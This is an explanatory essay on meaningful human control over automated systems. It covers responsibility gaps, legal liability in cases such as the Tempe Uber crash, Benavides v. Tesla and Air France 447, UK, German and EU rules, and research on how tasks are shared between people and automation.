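Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and not the humidity. The drawbridge failed the tracking condition because it rose when there was a strong reason for it to stay down. The manager understood the fault and what it could do, so the drawbridge arguably met the tracing condition, and blaming him is fair. By contrast, a program that recommended the right treatment for every patient on grounds nobody understands would track human reasons without being traceable to anyone's understanding.

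If every system met the tracing condition, Matthias's responsibility gap would rarely arise, because someone would always know enough to be responsible. But requiring someone to understand a complex learning system that well does not show that anyone can. An engineer who knows the system's limits and keeps it within them may understand enough without being able to predict each output. If even that is impossible, the condition implies that nobody should use the system, an option Matthias thought unrealistic.

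Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that designers can aim for. One of their examples is a hiring program that scores recorded video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

| Property | What it could require of the hiring program |
|---|---|
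| People define the situations in which the system may morally operate, and it stays within them | The employer decides in advance what the program may judge, taking account of discrimination and of applicants' control over how they present themselves |
| People and machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other | Employer, applicants and program mean the same thing by "teamwork" or "creativity" |
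| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | A manager who may overrule the program also has the time and information to assess applicants |
| The system's actions have explicit links to people who are aware of their responsibility | Records show who chose the pass mark, and that person knew how it would affect applicants |

The third property is the rule, taken from Flemisch's group, that responsibility should not exceed authority and authority should not exceed ability. The fourth requires that people know, when they make a decision, that it carries moral weight, and that investigators can later find the decisions that led to a harm. Finding those decisions is difficult when many people and devices have each contributed a little, as in the 737 MAX crashes.

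Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. They treat each as a matter of degree, but do not say how much of each is enough. They also point out that people can exercise meaningful control for bad ends, so an employer who deliberately used the program to exclude older applicants might meet every condition.

Even supporters of meaningful human control find it hard to apply. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports that researchers have interpreted the idea in diverging ways, and that critics have complained since 2015 that there is no agreed way to put it into practice. He and his colleagues have produced a score for automated driving that estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. His wider framework includes people far from the controls, such as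 designers and regulators. Including them is sensible because their choices often have more effect than the operator's, but counting more people as controllers also makes it easier for each to blame another.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that the idea is too restrictive for armed forces because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They prefer to borrow from "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to choose the means. They note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

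The objection holds against versions of meaningful human control that require a person to approve each action, but the 2018 conditions do not require this. A system can track a commander's reasons and be traceable to the commander's understanding without step-by-step supervision. Mission command also relies on the lieutenant knowing, when choosing what to do, that using the freedom badly can lead to blame and punishment. A machine has no such knowledge and cannot be blamed or punished, so if it takes the lieutenant's place, the commander must answer for choices that nobody else can answer for, which brings back Matthias's problem.

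### When the human is only a label

An organisation can also claim meaningful control without providing it. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their concern for the environment. They cite Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. The person's presence makes the algorithm look safe before it is used and provides someone to blame when it causes harm, as in Elish's crumple zone.

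Even a weak human check may stop some errors, and that is sometimes enough to justify it. But adding a person to a decision can also reduce its quality while making it look more accountable. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the person. The low-ability students in Douer and Meyer's study showed the same effect.

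Wilson and colleagues propose studying what supervisors do at work, including how often they overrule the machine, to find out whether they control it in practice or only in name. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a supervisor who never overrules an excellent machine may still be checking it properly, and one who often overrules it may be guessing. It would be more informative alongside the share of known errors the supervisor catches and the share of correct decisions the supervisor wrongly overrules. An employer who has measured neither has little basis for telling customers that a person is in control, or for blaming that person when something goes wrong.

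## Who is legally responsible when control is shared?

Courts decide whether a particular person or company meets the conditions of a particular rule, not who was to blame for an accident in general. Several rules can apply to the same event. For example, more than one could apply if a software fault makes a hospital pump deliver too much of a drug, a nurse silences the alarm without looking at the screen, and the patient dies.

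| Type of case | What the court has to decide | Usual standard of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal negligence | Did the nurse fall far below the care a reasonable nurse would take, and did this cause the death? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Punishment |
| Civil negligence | Did the nurse or the hospital fail to take reasonable care, and did this cause the death? | More likely than not | Compensation |
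| Product liability | Was the pump less safe than people were entitled to expect, and did the defect cause the death? | More likely than not | Compensation from the manufacturer, even a careful one |

Details of the law differ between countries, and some punish ordinary carelessness if it kills someone. If a nurse silences the alarm on a faulty pump and the patient dies, the nurse and the manufacturer could both be responsible, because the patient might have survived either the fault or the silenced alarm alone. Neither would be responsible if lightning had damaged a well-designed pump while the nurse was reviving another patient.

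### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KNAU (2019), an Arizona radio station, described her death as the first in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

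The NTSB reconstructed what the system perceived. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | The system's classification | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and driving along the next lane |
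| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified the object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It then treated the object as a new one that appeared to be standing still or moving along the road, when a continuous record would have shown a person walking across the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

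With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an imminent collision. As designed, it then did not brake for one second, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system gave Vasquez no warning when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

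The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of her path, it avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The braking system was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

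Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. Streaming records showed that her phone had played a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to it and had been checking messages on her work phone.

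The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could review the video from inside its cars but rarely did. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

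### One prosecution

Prosecutors treated the operator and the company differently. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 that county's prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally responsible. The decision about Vasquez went back to the local office. KNAU reported that the office had still not made it in November 2019. In 2020 a grand jury charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

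The case for prosecuting Vasquez is that her main task was to watch the road, Uber had trained her to do it, and its rules prohibited phone use. If she had looked up, Herzberg would probably have lived. Her defenders can reply that Uber gave one person a monitoring task that people are known to do badly, then removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction. This makes her resemble the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone, who absorbs blame that belongs to others. The comparison is only partly fair, because Vasquez had a clear view and working brakes, so she could have failed at her job even though Uber had designed it badly.

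Her plea does not show how a jury would have weighed these arguments, since a defendant may accept a lesser charge to avoid the risk of a worse outcome. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no court decided whether it was liable to them. The NTSB's findings are not a substitute for a verdict, because the board investigates accidents to prevent others, and US law does not allow its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages.

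### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides, 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

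CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* reports that McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's 33 per cent share of about $129 million in total losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

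The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he accepted that he was responsible for driving. According to Carscoops, the company argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

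That argument is strong if the product had nothing to do with the driver's recklessness, but weaker if the product made it more likely and the manufacturer could have foreseen this and guarded against it. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The jury evidently thought that both he and Tesla had failed. Its percentages express a judgement about fault, whereas Douer and Meyer's formula tries to measure each party's causal contribution.

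Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the regional federal court of appeals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026.

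In a brief filed that July, the Chamber and other business groups argued that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages were excessive. The worry that juries could set design standards case by case is reasonable. But if manufacturers could escape liability by matching their competitors, a whole industry could leave out a cheap and effective safeguard. Until the appeals court rules, the 33 per cent figure is a weak guide to how other cases will end.

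### Air France and Airbus on trial

French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible for the crash of Air France 447, in which an unprepared crew stalled the aircraft after its speed sensors iced over. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had been careless and negligent but that nobody had shown a certain causal link to the deaths, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). They were still civilly liable, as Bir (2026) notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*. The same conduct could therefore justify compensation without justifying a conviction.

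On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both Airbus and Air France. It found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor problems were and had not properly informed airlines' crews, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for such a failure or informed them adequately. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

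The main disagreement was about whether the companies' negligence caused the accident. This is uncertain if better-trained pilots might also have stalled the aircraft. The presiding judge in the appeal said that the first court had overlooked what led the pilots to act as they did. In her view, their actions resulted from poor preparation and did not relieve the companies of responsibility.

The appeal court found that the pilots had done as much as their abilities allowed and could not be blamed, though it did not rule out pilot error. This closely resembles the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability. The ruling does not imply that the companies alone caused the crash, because a court can recognise that someone contributed to a crash without blaming them for it. The official investigation found several contributing factors, including pilot error.

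Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, a trivial sum for either. In AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026), Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash and heads a Brazilian victims' association, said he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time. Both companies said they would appeal the conviction. France's highest court reviews questions of law and does not retry the facts, so it could still overturn the appeal court's approach to causation.

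In both the Tempe crash and the loss of flight 447, a person failed to control a vehicle after a company had prepared them badly. Arizona prosecuted only the driver, Vasquez, while France prosecuted only the companies. These outcomes are easier to reconcile because the pilots had died after struggling with a confusing failure, whereas Vasquez had not been looking at the road.

### Britain separates the user from the driving

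The courts in these cases applied rules written for ordinary drivers, companies and products. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead assigns duties to people and companies before an accident happens. It covers vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene immediately. A car that needs someone to watch the road this way, as Uber's test car and McGee's Tesla did, does not qualify, and the person at the wheel remains an ordinary driver.

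For vehicles that do qualify, the Act creates three roles:

- The **user-in-charge** sits in the vehicle and is in a position to control it but is not doing so.
- The **authorised self-driving entity** is a company or person with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally.
- The **licensed operator** oversees journeys without a user-in-charge, and has to detect and respond to problems.

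The Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, so the user commits no offence if it runs a red light. But the user must still be sober, awake and licensed to drive. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the user doesn't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen for other activities, but not a mobile phone.

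The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or a user who walks away from a car that has stopped in an illegal position. It also ends if the car properly demands that the user take over and the transition period allowed for this runs out. But the car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if its failure to do so leads to an offence, the user keeps the immunity.

The burden of proof is split between the user and the prosecution. A user who claims immunity must prove that they were in charge and, in general, that the transition period had not ended. If they instead argue that the car failed to handle their lack of response safely, they only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

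If a company's car kills someone, the company is not tried for dangerous driving in the user's place. Regulators can fine it or suspend the car's authorisation, and prosecutors can charge it if it misled regulators about safety. Prosecutors could also charge it with corporate manslaughter, but only if senior management played a substantial part in a gross failure. A death could therefore occur without anyone committing a crime. Supporters of this approach can argue that losing permission to operate would deter a company more than a fine like those in France, and that investigators learn more when they are not looking for someone to punish. Bereaved relatives such as Marinho may not consider that enough.

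None of this protects users yet, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, Parliament had still not approved one in October 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that rules on permits for automated passenger services have been in force since 15 May 2026.

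### German supervisors and European overseers

Germany legalised driverless vehicles in approved areas in 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires "technical supervision" by a natural person, who may work in a control centre. If, for example, a driverless shuttle is stuck behind a broken-down van and proposes crossing a solid line to get past, the supervisor must assess the proposal and decide whether to approve it. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle without delay when it signals that this is necessary.

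Under German law, the supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a low-risk stop if it cannot continue safely. The supervisor therefore has authority over some actions without being responsible for noticing every hazard. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties, and the manufacturer must show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements.

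In cars that still have a driver, a German rule from 2017 lets the driver look away while the car drives itself, but that person legally remains the driver. They must take over without undue delay when the car signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive itself as intended.

The EU's AI Act applies to a wider range of decisions, including those made with software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit. Article 14 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

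These articles come close to requiring that ability and authority go together, but they do not expressly require that the overseer have enough time. An employer could appoint a competent manager with full power to overrule a hiring program, then give her 500 applications a day. It is unsettled whether that would count as inadequate "support". The duties fall on the provider and the deployer, who face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act does not fine the overseer for missing an error, though other laws might make her responsible.

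The Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the second to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most of the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

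| Rule | Who has the duty | Part of control concerned |
|---|---|---|
| UK user-in-charge | The person in the vehicle | Execution ability: being fit and in position to take over |
| UK authorised self-driving entity | A company or person | The vehicle's sensemaking, decision-making and execution |
| UK licensed operator | A company or person | Sensemaking and response to problems when nobody is in charge inside |
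| German technical supervision | A natural person | Decision-making and execution authority: approving manoeuvres and deactivating the vehicle |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's provider | The overseer's sensemaking and ability to intervene |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system | The overseer's competence and authority |

### Who has to pay?

Breaking one of these duties does not automatically entitle a victim to compensation. In the EU, a victim who blames a product can turn to product liability rules. The Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, for example from an update it controls.

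The directive makes such claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

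Victims also do better under the directive when a driver and a manufacturer are both at fault. In Florida, Tesla had to compensate the victims for only its 33 per cent share of the losses. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party, such as the driver, helped cause the harm. On the figures in Benavides, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation and would have had to try to recover part of it from McGee. The directive does not itself provide for punitive damages.

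EU countries must write the revised rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. In October 2026, it was still unclear whether every country would meet the deadline. A victim in a country that misses it would usually have to rely on the old rules, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until national law implements it.

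The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a proven fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, an injured person in the EU will often find it easier to prove a case against the manufacturer of an AI system than against the organisation that used it carelessly. The revised product rules do little for someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program, because they cover injury, damage to property and loss of data but not a lost job opportunity.

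### A takeover request that comes too late

Suppose Anna is reading on the built-in screen of a car that is driving itself along a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour, as the law allows. The car detects a stopped lorry late and signals her to take over four seconds before it would hit the lorry. It does not brake. Anna looks up, grabs the wheel after three seconds and swerves into the next lane, where she hits and injures a motorcyclist.

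Her response time was close to the average in the takeover experiments. The car was about 122 metres from the lorry when it sounded the alarm. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it could have stopped in about 67 metres. The car could therefore have prevented the crash, but it was designed to leave the response to her, and she had almost no time to understand the problem.

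If this happened in England once the 2024 Act was fully in force, Anna would stop being the user-in-charge when she took the wheel. She would still be immune from prosecution for the swerve if it resulted from what the car had done and she had then driven as well as a careful and competent driver could reasonably be expected to in the circumstances. A court would have to decide whether such a driver would have checked the next lane when one second from a lorry. No court has yet applied this test.

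Anna's legal position would be simpler if she had kept reading and the car had hit the lorry. She would have kept her immunity if the transition period had still been running. If it had ended, she could argue that a four-second demand was not a proper one, or that the car had failed to deal safely with her lack of response. The law might therefore protect her better if she did nothing than if she tried to prevent the crash. The words "in the circumstances" should protect most people who make a reasonable attempt, but courts have not settled how much allowance they will make for a startled driver.

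The government also has not decided how long the transition period must be. The Act requires it to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The Department for Transport notes that the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, but that a draft UN regulation on automated driving leaves the manufacturer to justify the length. If Britain adopted a fixed minimum of 10 seconds, Anna could show that the car's demand was improper more easily than she could under a flexible standard.

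The motorcyclist could probably claim from the car's insurer. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer pays for accidents that an automated vehicle wholly or partly causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Lawyers might dispute whether the law covers an injury that happened while Anna was steering. Access to the car's data will probably be one of the main issues in such claims, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), because the data shows who was in control and when.

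Under German law, Anna would still have been the driver while she was reading. She would have no special immunity, but prosecutors would have to prove negligence. Her best defence would be that she took over without undue delay, and that the law requires the car to request a takeover with enough time to spare. Prosecutors could reply that the lorry was an obvious reason to take over earlier. The law does not make clear how much a driver who is allowed to look away is still expected to notice.

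The motorcyclist would not need to resolve that question to receive compensation. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable, up to a legal limit, for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Compulsory insurance covers the claim. Anna would also be liable as the driver unless she could show that she was not at fault.

The motorcyclist could sue the manufacturer as well. If the car was placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and Germany had implemented the revised directive, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose the car's data and design documents. The manufacturer might argue that the car could not have detected the lorry earlier. That would explain the late request but not why the car failed to brake in the remaining four seconds. If the court found the car defective, the manufacturer would owe the motorcyclist full compensation even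 if Anna's swerve had also been careless.

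## Can changing the allocation reduce these risks?

A designer could have prevented Anna's crash by allowing the car to brake. Designers can also leave some of the work to the person, move control between person and machine as conditions change, or check a planned allocation for gaps before anyone relies on it. These changes often reduce one risk but increase another.

### Keeping the person active

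If people lose their understanding when a machine does everything, an obvious remedy is an intermediate level of automation, where the person still does part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which thirty people performed a dynamic control task at a range of automation levels. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both generated options, chose one and carried it out.

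Automating the last step, carrying out the choice, improved performance most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer both generated options than when either did so alone, perhaps because people spent time comparing the two sets.

A flight-simulation study, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, found that pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they performed the final action themselves than under full automation. This result fits the paper's warning against automating a task whenever possible. An intermediate level of automation seems to work better when it leaves the person a step of their own than when it has them duplicate the computer's work.

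Designers can also return a whole task to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants watched for failures in an automated engine task during three 30-minute sessions, while also tracking a target and managing fuel. For the first 40 minutes, they missed many failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes, and they detected significantly more of the automation's failures once it resumed.

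The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it does not show how often people would need such a period of manual work. During those 10 minutes, participants also had an extra task to do without help, which could be dangerous in a busy cockpit.

*Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* concluded that switching between manual and automatic control in very short cycles disrupts people who have several tasks. But in a related experiment, *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation*, pilots tracked a target less accurately as the cycles grew longer. The best cycle length therefore probably depends on the task, and nobody has found one that suits every task.

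### Two pairs of hands on one wheel

The driver and the car can also steer at the same time. In haptic shared control, a motor applies force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and can give way or push back.

Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, describes a way to work out who is leading. It calculates a quantity for each party over a short period:

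w = average of (that party's turning force × the car's sideways speed)

Force and speed are both positive in the same direction, for example to the left. A clearly positive w means that the party is pushing the way the car is moving. If w is positive for both parties, the driver is leading and the car is helping. If the driver's is positive and the car's is negative, the driver is leading against resistance. If only the car's is positive, the car is leading, but Wada notes that it is then hard to tell whether the driver is going along with it or resisting. This distinction matters most for safety, because a resisting driver may have seen something that the car has missed.

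Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in *Sharing Control With Haptics*, measured the benefit with 42 drivers in a simulator. On curves, shared control reduced the largest sideways error by 11 per cent compared with manual driving, and drivers made 16 per cent fewer steering reversals. Full automation reduced the error by 35 per cent. Keeping the driver involved therefore meant losing about two-thirds of automation's improvement in routine steering. That loss may be worth accepting if the automation sometimes fails, but not if it almost never does.

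Drivers can also come to depend on the guidance force. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, switched it off without warning while 32 people were driving in a simulator. Drivers who had received continuous guidance steered worse for a short time. Drivers who had received guidance only when they strayed more than half a metre from the lane centre did not steer worse, but they had kept to the centre less accurately while the guidance worked.

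Wada suggests adjusting the help to the driver's skill, so that the task stays easier than unaided driving but hard enough to learn from. For example, a parking aid could apply less force as the driver improves. This might reduce the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, although a driver who bought the aid to avoid effort may not want less help.

### Who should decide when control moves?

Control can also move in response to what is happening, on the system's decision in adaptive automation and on the operator's in adaptable automation.

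An adaptive system needs a trigger for changing the allocation. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists five kinds: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signs such as brain activity, a model of the operator, and combinations of these. Events are easy to detect, but designers have to anticipate them, and they do not show whether the operator needs help. Measures of the operator can indicate this but are harder to interpret.

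In one experiment, people supervised simulated air and ground vehicles. The adaptive system switched on automatic target recognition only for people who were noticing too few changes on a map. They then noticed more changes and reported a lower workload than people who had the same help all the time, who did better than those with no help. This suggests that selective help can work better than constant help.

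Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both how much the machine did and for how long. People alternated between manual control and low, intermediate or high automation, which ran for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time. They also had to monitor a second display.

How well people performed and understood the main task depended mainly on the level of automation. They performed best with low automation. Intermediate automation gave them better awareness but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time under automation mattered more for the second display, which people monitored better when the main task was automated for longer.

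The benefits of the level and the schedule of automation were also not additive. Low automation gave the best performance on the main task, but not when it ran for 60 per cent of the time, the share that was best for the second display. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best level from one study and the best schedule from another will work best together.

A recent US Army study compared changes that pilots approved with changes that a system imposed. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: respond to lights, follow radio instructions, track a target and manage fuel. When the estimated workload rose too high, the system selected the task whose automation would bring the most relief. When workload fell too low, it selected a task to give back. In some sessions it made the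 change itself, and in others it only changed the colour of a switch and left the choice to the pilot. These are the averages across the two displays in the study:

| Measure | Pilot approved changes | System imposed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: perceiving the facts (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Awareness: understanding them (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Awareness: projecting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
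| Score on the radio task | 69% | 44% |
| Workload as pilots rated it (0 to 100) | 60.8 | 61.6 |

Pilots understood the situation better when they approved the changes, and their rated workload was about the same. They perceived slightly less, possibly because they were attending to the switches. The gain in understanding is less general than it looks, because one of the questions was which tasks had been automatic, and pilots who had just pressed the switches had an advantage in answering it.

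Vogl and colleagues also recommend hiding the panel that explained the system's workload estimates, because they conclude it harmed understanding and projection. But their published averages show better projection with the panel (0.63) than without it (0.29). Their advice to let pilots approve changes has much better support than their advice to hide the panel.

An earlier paper, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation*, reported better results when the machine controlled the switching between manual and automatic modes. One group worked with a system that switched a tracking task between the two modes according to their brain activity. Another group, in a separate experiment, did the switching themselves. They reported a higher workload and were less aware of the gauge settings than the first group.

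The two results may differ because the Army pilots only had to accept or ignore a suggestion, while people who switched tasks themselves also had to notice when they needed help. A system that suggests changes may therefore give people much of the relief of adaptive automation and the understanding that comes from choosing. It still needs a default for a person who cannot respond, such as the fighter pilot who blacked out over Arizona.

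### Confusion and bad timing

When control moves between human and machine, people can lose track of who holds it. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) lists this "mode confusion" as a disadvantage of its own design for supervising uncrewed naval vessels.

Their design assigns a different level of automation to each stage of the control loop. For example, the system gathers and filters sensor data by itself but needs approval for an action that could escalate a conflict. The four naval experts who reviewed the designs preferred different levels for different stages, though only two of them reviewed this mixed version. Nobody measured whether operators performed better with it, or how often they lost track of who was in control.

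Control can also move back and forth too quickly. Suppose a system automates a task when the pilot's estimated workload reaches 60 points and returns it when workload falls below 50. If the task accounts for 20 points, automating it lowers the workload to 40. The system therefore returns the task at once, workload rises to 60 again, and the cycle restarts. To avoid this, the thresholds must satisfy:

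takeover threshold − return threshold ≥ workload of the task

If the system takes over a task when the pilot's workload reaches 60, it should return the task only when workload falls below a second threshold, set at 40 or lower. A wider gap between the thresholds prevents the task from switching back and forth, but a bored pilot then waits longer for something to do.

Even a stable system can reallocate tasks at a bad moment. It may return a task to the pilot during a quiet minute just before an engine fails, or take one away halfway through a manoeuvre. In the Army study, the system could look five seconds ahead because it had access to the simulation's script. A system in a real cockpit would have to predict events without a script, so its timing would probably be worse.

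Nylin and colleagues propose that the automation should monitor the controller's situation as well as the traffic, and request help when the controller can think about the question. It would adapt the timing of its requests but keep the level of detail the same, so that the controller knows what to expect. They developed the idea with a single scripted traffic scenario. The proposal depends on the automation detecting early that it is reaching its limits, which it cannot do in a sudden failure.

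Another proposal assigns authority according to the quality of information. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) considers autonomous vehicles in a freight yard or warehouse under a central control system. The central system normally decides, but its information about a piece of equipment may be out of date, or the equipment may report too little about its own state. An approaching vehicle with good sensors may then have better information than the central system.

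| | Equipment reports its state well | Equipment reports little |
|---|---|---|
| Central information is current and consistent | The central system decides | The vehicle decides during its final approach, then reports back |
| Central information is old or inconsistent | The vehicle trusts its own sensors and flags the problem | The vehicle stops and waits for clearance |

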